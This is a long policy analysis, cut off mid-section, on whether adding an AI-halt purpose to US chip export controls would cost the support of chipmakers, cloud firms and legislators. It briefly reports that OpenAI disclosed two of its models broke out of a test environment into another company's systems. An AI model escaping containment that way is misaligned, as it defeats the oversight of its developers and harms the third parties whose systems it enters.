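# Would Adding a Halt Purpose Erode Support for Chip Export Controls?

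## What the controls do and what a halt purpose would add

Export controls require a government license to send listed goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep those chips from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. In November 2026 it extended them to remote access, the use of advanced chips over the internet from another country without importing them.

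The official purpose of the chip export controls is national security. Some people also want them to help governments order a halt, which means stopping or deliberately slowing the training of the most capable AI models. A government that knows where the chips are and can decide who uses them already has part of what it needs to do this. Adding a halt purpose would mean openly stating this aim alongside national security. That might attract people who fear advanced AI no matter who builds it, but it might also lose the support of the chipmakers, cloud companies, allied governments and legislators who tolerate the controls because the target is China.

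### How a chip control works

The main laws that let the US government restrict exports include the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Chips come under the 2018 Act, which covers dual-use items, those with both civilian and military uses.

*Export Control Reform* (2019), in the U.S. Code, requires the president to control exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Commerce Secretary runs the controls day to day, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The Secretary keeps one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten the United States. The Secretary also issues licenses, attaches conditions to them, and can suspend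 or revoke them. A company may get an individual notice that it needs a license for something it used to ship without one. The White House can also be more directly involved. When BIS (2026) announced the November remote-access rule, it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it. If a data center in Malaysia orders AI servers from a factory in Taiwan, the chips fall under entry 3A090 on the BIS list and the servers under 4A090. Even if neither has ever been in the United States, BIS claims authority over both through the foreign direct product rule. The rule brings a foreign-made item under US law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a plant that relies on them. Practically every advanced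 AI chip meets this test. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, the October 2022 package consisted of new and expanded versions of this rule, new list entries, controls on end users and end uses, and limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chip projects.

The Malaysian buyer now needs a license because of where it is. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries where these chips require a license, but excluded qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. A sale anywhere in the world also needs a license if the exporter knows that the data center will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China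 or another arms-embargoed country. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and it counts linked data centers as one. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs the license wherever the firm itself is, so opening a foreign subsidiary does not exempt a Chinese company. The requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31.

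If the same servers are sold to an American AI company in Texas, nobody needs an export license because the servers don't leave the country. The chip rules also don't limit what the company trains on them.

### The purposes in the law and in the rules

The 2018 Act has a statement of policy with seven purposes for which the government may control exports:

- to keep items out of weapons proliferation, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure
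- to preserve American military superiority
- to strengthen the defense industrial base
- to carry out foreign policy, including the protection of human rights
- to meet obligations under international agreements
- to help US and allied forces work together
- to keep security controls focused on technologies that could pose a serious threat

AI safety does not appear among them, and neither does slowing a technology down for everyone.

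Some of this language could be read to cover a halt. If the United States joined an international agreement to halt frontier training, controls that carried it out would meet an international obligation. A president might also declare a halt to be foreign policy. The language would fit a halt that Washington pursued alone much less well. Under the same statement of policy, the United States should maintain its leadership in science and technology, and officials should avoid controls that damage it. Another paragraph limits the whole authority to action "in furtherance of all of the objectives". Few rules could pass that test if a judge applied it literally, but opponents could cite it against any export rule meant to slow American AI companies.

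BIS has kept to the security purposes in its chip rules. The founding rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited concerns about China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. The closest BIS came to safety language was in the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarizes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". These were conditions for getting chips and models and did not limit how fast anyone could build. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November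 2026. It justified the remote-access rule it issued at the same time on the older grounds of preventing circumvention and protecting national security.

Even the security purpose is not fully settled. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the American frontier. It then began to consider them case by case. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, could not tell from this change whether Washington wanted to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it develops. Adding a halt purpose would therefore give another aim to a policy whose supporters already disagree about what it is for.

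Seven instruments come up again and again in the argument. The first three are executive rules or proposals, and the other four are bills:

- Chip licensing: BIS requires licenses for listed AI chips going to China and a growing number of other places.
- Remote-access rules: since November 19, 2026, a license is also necessary for chips bound for data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.
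- Customer identification: cloud companies would have to verify who rents their computers and, in some versions, report large training runs; BIS already makes customer checks a condition of some chip licenses.
- Chip Security Act: exported advanced chips would need location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the country where its license puts it.
- AI OVERWATCH Act: Congress could review and block sales of advanced chips to adversary countries, much as it can with arms sales.
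- Remote Access Security Act: the 2018 Act would cover remote use of controlled chips by foreign persons.
- MATCH Act: the United States would press allied makers of chipmaking equipment to match its own restrictions on China.

### What a halt would need

The two purposes differ most in whom they must restrict. A security control succeeds if it keeps chips from particular users, while a halt has to bind everyone who could train a frontier model. Because the leading developers are American, tightening the rules on China cannot close this gap.

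Export controls can partly cover users in allied countries, because their chips cross a border. Participants in the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo thought it "quite doable" to attach conditions to chips exported to overseas data centers, such as screened users and approved locations. They thought this would be harder for data centers in the United States, because renting out a machine that stays in place is legally different from shipping one. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to address that difference, but only for foreign customers. Even if the bill passed, export law would not cover an American company training a model in an American data center.

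A halt also requires knowledge of training runs. License records show who received chips and in which country, but not whether the owner is running a weather forecast, serving a chatbot or training the next frontier model. Proposals for a halt usually limit the total number of calculations in one run, so someone has to count them, and developers can spread a run over many sites or accounts. Several members of the working group pointed out that if a sensitive job could be split across ten clusters, the reporting threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Tang and Tran add that detecting such splits would mean comparing the behavior of many accounts, and that the burden would fall mostly on lawful users. Location verification does not show what a chip is computing, though early versions can place a chip to within a few hundred miles, which is good enough to notice many smuggled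 chips.

Last, somebody must be able to stop a run in progress. Export controllers usually enforce their rules by threatening to withhold future shipments. Under the November rule, data centers that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat may work on a company that wants to keep growing, but it is a slow way to stop one that already has all the chips it needs for a run due to finish in two months. Cloud companies could act faster, since they meter usage for billing and can cut off a customer at once. Remote disabling, a built-in means of switching a chip off or limiting it from a distance, would go further. Nvidia has stressed that its own location software cannot do this.

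Export controls did restrict an American company's products in one recent case. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to temporarily block access to new models from the AI company Anthropic, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts. A halt would apply to the training of models rather than to access to finished ones.

### Who wants to build the capacity

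The most explicit plan is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025). One of the eight authors belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, or processing power. They mention 10^25 calculations as a possible starting ceiling, a level that developers had passed by 2023. They prefer this measure to tests of what a model can do, because tests cannot rule out dangers nobody thought to test for. They accept that any fixed number goes out of date as training becomes more efficient, and would have experts revise it regularly.

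Their scheme combines technical limits, traceability tools and regulation, and they argue that it fails if any one is missing. The technical limits are built into the hardware. Under "offline licensing", for instance, a chip gets a budget of calculations and slows down or stops when the budget runs out, until an authority issues a new license. The authors think a version in firmware, the low-level software on the chip, could be ready within a year, though a well-resourced owner might tamper with it. Sealed supervisor processors would be much harder to defeat but would take several years to develop. The traceability tools track chips and users through a world registry of production, records of each chip's owners, and customer identification at cloud companies. Regulation adds legal force through caps on chip production and export controls with quotas for each buyer.

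People worried about China already want many of these measures for security reasons, including customer checks, chip tracking and export licenses. But Al Ramiah and colleagues would apply the limits to every country, under an international body modeled on the nuclear inspectorate, and would ration chips even for lawful buyers. They write that they do not assume the political will for this exists. The paper is best read as a list of possible measures, and it offers little evidence on whether those measures could keep political support once they were known as a way to pause AI development.

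On July 28, 2026, a much larger group made a much vaguer request. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading AI companies warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, wrote that day that the statement "is not a call to stop." A copy of the list that the programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening in *Pacing the Frontier* has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The total soon passed 1,200.

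The signatories' prominence mattered more than their number. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. But support was uneven, and Elon Musk's xAI was absent. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relayed a count that 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind had signed.

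The timing helped, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The companies also had a commercial reason to turn to the government. According to experts cited in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want an outside party that can verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules.

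The text that the signatories endorsed does not mention chips, licenses or cloud rules. A signatory could want all of the mechanisms that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, or only a treaty negotiation and better monitoring. The published comments range from an OpenAI researcher who wants the option of "an indefinite ban on AI development" to another who is "not in favor of stopping". The 1,200 signatories therefore shouldn't be counted as supporters of a halt purpose in chip controls.

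Other proposals would not change export law. In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A company that ignored a shutdown order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, Roll Call reports.

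The FRONTIER Act would create a similar power to restrict a frontier model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes that power as "the exclusive means" for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, BIS could not then use export controls, including those on chips, to restrict a model for that reason.

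### Three meanings of "adding a halt purpose"

People who argue about adding a halt purpose often mean different things by it. It can mean writing the purpose into law. Congress could add AI safety to the purposes listed in the 2018 Act, or BIS could cite it as a ground for a new rule. This would change what officials may lawfully aim at, but would not by itself give them information about any training run.

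Adding a halt purpose can also mean adding a new function to the controls, such as reports on large runs, location checks or remote disabling. The controls can gain such a function without officially adopting a halt purpose. In its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, BIS cited security when it required buyers to screen for unauthorized remote users and applicants to list remote users tied to eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the same kind of record-keeping for a pause, extended to all customers.

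Adding a halt purpose can also mean publicly associating a chip bill with a halt, without changing its text. Advocates of a halt might endorse the bill as a step toward their goal, or a sponsor might quote them in support of it. Opponents can then attack the bill as an attempt to stop AI.

The July statement suggests that this kind of association is hard to manage. thezvi credits its success partly to careful wording, since the drafters wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigns had said pause or shutdown, and they separated preparing from acting. That is one sympathetic observer's judgment, and nobody tested a blunter version. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained that the result was "softpedaling". thezvi adds that opponents ignored the distinctions from the start. Friendlier readers ignored them too.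 The headlines on both Stan's and Nolan's reports described a request for a way to slow AI down, although both reporters explained in the text that nobody was asking for a slowdown now. If a statement this cautious was taken for a slowdown plan within a day, a chip bill with an explicit halt clause is unlikely to be read more carefully.

### Consent points

How much any of this matters depends on who objects. A consent point is an actor whose refusal can stop a control or make it largely ineffective. For a bill, the House, the Senate and the president are consent points. So is any group of 41 senators, because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. Congress often attaches export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, because it passes nearly every year, but that bill must get past the same consent points. *Important Asia Provisions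 in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compared the two chambers' versions in mid-October 2026, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate version had only come out of committee.

After enactment, the controls need the consent of more parties. BIS has to write and enforce the rules. Chipmakers have to design any feature that the law requires. The Dutch and Japanese governments, among others, decide whether their own companies may sell China the equipment that American firms may not. Congress stated in the 2018 Act that controls shared with other countries are the most effective, and that controls the United States imposes alone on widely available goods are generally less effective.

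A control that needs several consents fails if any one is refused, so losing one can outweigh gaining many sympathizers. Suppose a control needs five independent consents, each 90 percent likely. The chance of getting all five is about 59 percent. If a halt purpose cuts one of them to 45 percent, the overall chance falls to about 30 percent, and even making the other four certain would only raise it to 45 percent. These numbers are invented, and real consents are not independent, since a president who backs a bill brings senators along. But the arithmetic shows why 1,200 signatures from AI companies might not make up for one lost supplier country or a few lost senators. New supporters help most when they can persuade someone whose consent is needed.

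The AI Diffusion Rule is a recent example of a control that lost the support it needed. It was among the broadest chip rules BIS ever issued, and the government gave up on enforcing it after four months, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, as Morrison Foerster describes. A new administration had taken office in the meantime, so the protests may not have been decisive.

The three meanings of a halt purpose differ in whose approval they need. Writing it into the 2018 Act requires both houses of Congress and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the president. BIS can add some reporting duties on its own. The November rule, for example, took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for public comment afterward. Public association with a halt needs no one's approval, so PauseAI can endorse a chip bill even if the bill's sponsor keeps every mention of a halt out of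 the text.

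## How chipmakers would respond

Chipmakers lobby the people who decide on export controls, and they would have to build any location check or shut-off that a law required. Nvidia matters most. In early 2025 it had over 80 percent of the market for the graphics processors that AI developers use. Since then it has campaigned against one chip control after another, none of which had a halt purpose. Its past opposition is therefore a baseline for judging how much more a halt purpose would provoke.

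### Nvidia's campaigns against security controls

Nvidia used to rely mostly on trade associations to argue its case. It spent $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, according to Goldman's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* (2025). When an interviewer asked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2024 about the Biden administration's latest restrictions, which covered chipmaking equipment and software, he replied that "interactions with the administration have been great."

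Nvidia dropped this restraint on January 13, 2025, when the administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to most of the world. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". He also wrote that it was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would do nothing for American security. Nvidia was accusing officials of using China as a cover long before anyone in government proposed a halt purpose.

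Nvidia's tone probably changed between December and January largely because the December restrictions covered other companies' products going to China, while the January rule covered Nvidia's own products going nearly everywhere. Politics mattered too, since Biden had a week left in office and Finkle's post was full of praise for Trump.

The next fight was over the GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan 2025 amendment to the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them. It also called for denying export licenses for the most powerful chips, starting at a total processing performance of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's score. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who introduced it, called it an "America First amendment".

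In September 2025 Nvidia responded to the Gain AI Act by saying that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. It compared the act to the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction". "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI could destroy humanity. In its campaign, Nvidia treated both measures as the work of the same people.

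The label misdescribed the GAIN AI Act. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the act because, he argued, every advanced chip sold abroad is one the United States cannot use "to accelerate American R&D and economic growth". That is an argument for building AI faster at home. Banks could also easily answer the accusation by pointing out that the amendment kept chips from China and gave them to Americans.

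Lawmakers dropped the act from the defense bill anyway, shortly after Huang met Trump in December 2025 and argued against it, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Huang told reporters that he supported export controls in general but that this act was "even more detrimental" than the AI Diffusion Rule. On the same visit he complained that state AI laws would "drag this industry into a halt", which suggests he would use similar language against a law that did aim at a halt.

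It is unclear how much Nvidia's campaign contributed to this result. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, written by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell while the act was pending, noted that the House version of the bill had no such provision and that the administration opposed such restrictions. The act might have failed even without any lobbying. There is no sign that the "doomer" label itself changed anyone's vote.

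Howell's own objection is more useful for predicting the response to a halt purpose. He wrote that chip controls existed to keep the most advanced technology from China, and that the GAIN AI Act strayed from that purpose into industrial policy by rationing less advanced chips in favor of American buyers. A critic can make this argument without defending Nvidia's revenue or disputing that China is a threat. It would apply with more force to a halt purpose, because the purpose the GAIN AI Act added at least favored American companies, whereas a halt would restrain them.

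Nvidia took up the same fight again in 2026, joined by AMD, its main American rival. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, relays a September 29 Politico report that both companies were pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to remove or soften chip provisions in the new defense bill. They targeted the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Senate had put into its version of the bill in July, and changes to the Chip Security Act. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and close a large market to American companies.

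CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), published on December 1, reported a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, helped run the effort and helped direct the association's lobbying. The total is uncertain, because Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find a source in the filings for $3.7 million of it. He found that Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for 2025. Even $4.97 million is about ten times what Nvidia spent in 2023.

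### Two readings of the record

One possible reading is that a halt purpose would lose little support among chipmakers because they already oppose the controls. Nvidia called a China-focused amendment the work of doomers even though the amendment had nothing to do with stopping AI, so a sponsor gains nothing with chipmakers by avoiding the subject. If opponents will make the accusation whatever the text says, the sponsor might as well include the halt purpose and gain any support it brings.

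The other reading is that Nvidia would no longer need to persuade anyone that a chip bill was a disguised attempt to slow AI, because a halt would be one of the bill's stated purposes. Companies now disagree about chip controls because some gain from them and others lose, but they might unite against a measure that threatened all of them.

The first reading depends on Nvidia already doing all it can, which is doubtful. Its lobbying budget has grown quickly but is still tiny for a company its size. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia earns its reported 2025 lobbying budget in about ten minutes. It could spend far more if it saw a threat to its whole business.

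Nvidia could also withdraw some of its cooperation with the existing controls. It designed weaker chips to comply with earlier rules, and it has built software to locate its products. A company can comply with a law and still do the minimum, design a required feature slowly, or challenge the rule in court. A halt that depended on new chip hardware would need much more help from Nvidia than a licensing rule does.

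The second reading depends on whether the industry is divided, and the GAIN AI Act is the best test of that. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the act and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Both companies design some chips of their own, but they are also among Nvidia's largest customers, and the act would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. They could cite security as a respectable reason to back a measure that also served their interests.

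Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act would not carry over to a halt. Microsoft stood to get more chips under the act, and a halt would limit what it could do with them. It might accept a halt for other reasons, such as fear of the technology or confidence that its rivals would have to stop too. But it would no longer have the commercial reason it had in 2025, so the second reading looks right on this point.

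AMD fits the second reading less well, because it was never much of an ally of the controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that in September 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the most advanced chips "should be export controlled", then argued that the United States must not miss the chance to spread American technology abroad. AMD accepts controls on the best chips and wants to sell the next tier down. Nvidia holds much the same position, and a year later the two were lobbying together. A halt purpose could not unite them further, though it might lead AMD to stop accepting controls on the most advanced chips.

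The equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines are used in chip factories, have argued for years that when Washington restricts them alone, Dutch and Japanese competitors take the orders. That gives them some reason to like a measure such as the MATCH Act, which would push the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose the same limits. A halt that only restricted training runs would barely affect their business. But the scheme by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes caps on chip production, and fewer chips would mean fewer new factories and fewer machines. Equipment makers would probably fight that kind of halt as hard as Nvidia would.

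In these positions, companies tend to support controls that burden someone else. A halt purpose would burden more of them, which would weaken the coalition even if Nvidia's position did not change.

A halt purpose would also change what companies can say in public. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested that China should get leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. The security framing made that position look disloyal. By late summer, after Huang had personally persuaded Trump to let Nvidia resume some sales to China, executives were openly arguing for selling American technology abroad. The taboo had weakened, but in December 2026 Huang still assured senators that national security came first and that Nvidia would not tolerate the diversion of its chips to China. No such taboo protects a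 plan to stop American AI development, so a company could oppose that plan and call its opposition patriotic.

### What a halt would put at stake

A halt would also put much more of chipmakers' revenue at risk. It could affect sales everywhere, including in the United States, whereas a China control affects sales to China and, if it also covers smuggling routes, a few other countries.

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $115.8 billion. About 93 percent of that, or $107.7 billion, came from data centers, which is roughly $36 billion a month. The table assumes that a halt reduces data-center sales by 10 percent and compares the loss with three estimates of what China is worth to Nvidia.

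| | Per quarter | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| All data-center sales, at the latest rate | $107.7 billion | $431 billion |
| A 10 percent fall in those sales | $10.8 billion | $43 billion |
| China at its best, by Huang's 2025 estimate | $12.5 billion | $50 billion |
| China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 | $4.3 billion | $17 billion |
| China with 8 percent of a $50 billion market | $1 billion | $4 billion |

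The $50 billion figure comes from Huang, who told investors in August 2025 that China could be worth that much to Nvidia that year if it could sell competitive products there. The $17 billion is what Nvidia reported for China, including Hong Kong. The last row is a rough guess at the current figure. It is based on a projection by the research firm Bernstein, cited by Mills, that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, and on the assumption that the whole market is worth $50 billion.

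On these numbers, a 10 percent fall in worldwide orders would cost Nvidia about ten times what it now earns in China. Losing its current Chinese sales for a year would cost it about three and a half days of data center revenue. The only figure in the table larger than the 10 percent fall is for a fully open Chinese market, which has become less likely as Beijing steers its companies toward Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Nvidia has fought hard over China partly because that market might one day be worth $50 billion a year to it, and a halt could put as much at risk in markets where it already sells.

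It is uncertain whether a halt to training would reduce orders by 10 percent, or at all, because developers could still buy chips. Most chips that can train a model can also run finished ones, so a developer barred from training a bigger model could use the same hardware to serve more customers. The size of the fall would depend on the share of chip purchases intended for frontier training and how much of that share buyers would redirect to other work. Nobody outside the companies knows the first share well. If it were 30 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, and buyers redirected two thirds of those purchases, orders would fall by 10 percent. Orders would fall by 30 percent, or about $129 billion a year, if buyers redirected none of those purchases, and would not fall if they redirected all of them.

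Chipmakers could plausibly redirect many of their sales from training to running existing models. Demand for existing models is large, and companies that could not compete by training bigger models might compete by offering faster answers or cheaper service. A halt might also create new sales if regulators approved only chips with built-in metering, because some owners would have to replace their hardware.

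Many customers, however, buy chips now because they expect the next generation of models to be far more useful. If a halt ended that expectation, they might cancel orders for chips they didn't plan to use for training. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, so its growth would slow sharply even if orders only stayed flat. Investors would probably react to that prospect as soon as a halt purpose became law, before anyone used it.

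The design of the measure therefore matters a lot to chipmakers. They could accept a rule requiring developers to report large training runs, which might cost chipmakers almost nothing. Production caps and per-buyer quotas would directly limit their sales. The term "halt purpose" covers both kinds of measure, so a bill that stated the purpose without specifying the means would give Nvidia strong reason to expect caps or quotas.

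### The objection to remote disabling

Nvidia objects most firmly to remote disabling, and its objection predates any serious talk of adding a halt purpose. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down.

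Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a built-in shut-off, since anyone who gained the means to trigger it could disable every chip that had it. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read the traffic, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and the plan failed. Reber also rejected the comparison with software that lets owners find or wipe their phones remotely, because the owner chooses to use that software and controls it.

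The chipmakers' objection is partly a sound engineering argument and partly a sales argument. A central shut-off creates a single point of failure, although a careful design could reduce the danger by requiring several parties to approve each use. The worry about sales is also justified, because a Chinese buyer who thinks Washington can switch off a data center has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and a buyer in Brazil or Saudi Arabia might have one too.

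Since then, Nvidia has softened its position on location tracking but not on shut-offs. It now offers software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang described to the Senate in December 2026 as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. Nvidia presents it as a service that helps owners and the company track equipment. Huang noted at the same hearing that some customers and countries might refuse it, so customer resistance could limit even location checks.

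A halt purpose would make a compromise on shut-offs harder. If the aim is only to keep chips from China, a disabling feature needs to affect only stolen or diverted chips, and honest customers can expect never to encounter it. Halting frontier training would require the feature to work on honest customers' chips too, because those chips train frontier models. The offline licensing that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would avoid a remote signal, but customers would still depend on an outside authority to keep their chips running. Nvidia could easily present that dependence as the kill switch it had warned about, and the Cyberspace Administration of China could cite the American law as proof.

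### The Huang scandal and Huang's testimony

Nvidia lost much of its standing to argue with Congress about China in the autumn of 2026, after reports that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by a senator, and investigators want to know whether any of it reached China.

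The allegations quickly had consequences. On November 11 senior lawmakers of both parties were citing them as a reason for tighter chip controls, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). A week later, IANS's *Ex-Nvidia chief Huang agrees to Senate appearance over chip exports* (2026) described Huang as a former chief executive. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* called his departure a resignation, while CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026) called it an ouster. He was chief executive again when House members questioned him in private on December 1. On December 3 a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

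That day Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), was conciliatory. He wrote that the government "sets policy" and that Nvidia's job is to comply fully. He listed new compliance posts, a board committee on national security and export control, and Fleet Intelligence. He also offered to share information with the government, saying no company could stop smuggling alone. He apologized for his personal conduct. He also wrote that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy, had never given her confidential information, and had received no official warning about her.

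Huang's one real concession in person was to say, when asked about diversion, that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) presents this as a change of mind. He did not extend the concession to Megaspeed. According to Decoding Fox News' transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026), he said in the second hour that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the equipment there with what it had shipped, and found no evidence to support the claims. But he also said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the press, so its checks can hardly have been complete.

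Huang gave up much less on tighter controls. His written statement endorses no bill and no specific new restriction. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that when Senator Katie Britt asked why he still wanted to sell some chips to China, he replied that older generations of American technology should be allowed to compete abroad if the government permits it. His tone toward Congress had changed much more than his position, which was close to what he had been saying for years. In Decoding Fox News's transcript of the third hour, Senator Ruben Gallego reads back a May 2025 remark in which Huang told investors that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad".

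Huang does seem to shift his position in one line of the statement. He wrote that America should always have "access to the most advanced chips first", which is very nearly the principle of the GAIN AI Act, a bill he had lobbied Trump to defeat a year earlier. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked why Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed while American companies were clamoring for the same chips. Huang answered that America "doesn't represent 100% of the world's computing market". He seems to accept in principle that American buyers should come first, while keeping the freedom to decide what that means in practice.

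Nvidia sells chips to manufacturers, which build them into computers for data centers and cloud companies, which rent the computers to others. When Senator Andy Kim asked about the people at the end of that chain, Huang said that they were not his customers and that identifying them was "a real problem for the world, for us". Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, because it moves the responsibility to someone else, but the claim is largely true. This matters for any halt, because even a cooperative Nvidia could not tell the government who was training a frontier model.

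The scandal has weakened Nvidia, the main opponent, only on the security argument, so it may not help a bill that adds a halt purpose. Senators of both parties attacked Huang over chips that may have reached China, and he could not defend smuggling. But he kept Trump, his most important ally. Trump called him twice during his absence from the company, Mollman and Feldman report, and wrote during the hearing that Huang should be left to get on with his work if investigators found nothing important. If the next chip bill also aimed to make a halt possible, Nvidia could talk about American leadership instead of smuggling. Huang's written statement had already argued that "America must win the global AI competition."

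## How cloud companies would respond to wider customer identification

A customer identification rule would fall mainly on cloud companies, because they deal directly with the users whom Huang said Nvidia could not identify. Since 2024 the US government has proposed one such rule and adopted a remote-access rule that requires similar checks in practice, and the House has passed a bill that could lead to more. All three measures target foreign users, so none would give the government enough information to enforce a halt on American developers.

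### The January 2024 proposal

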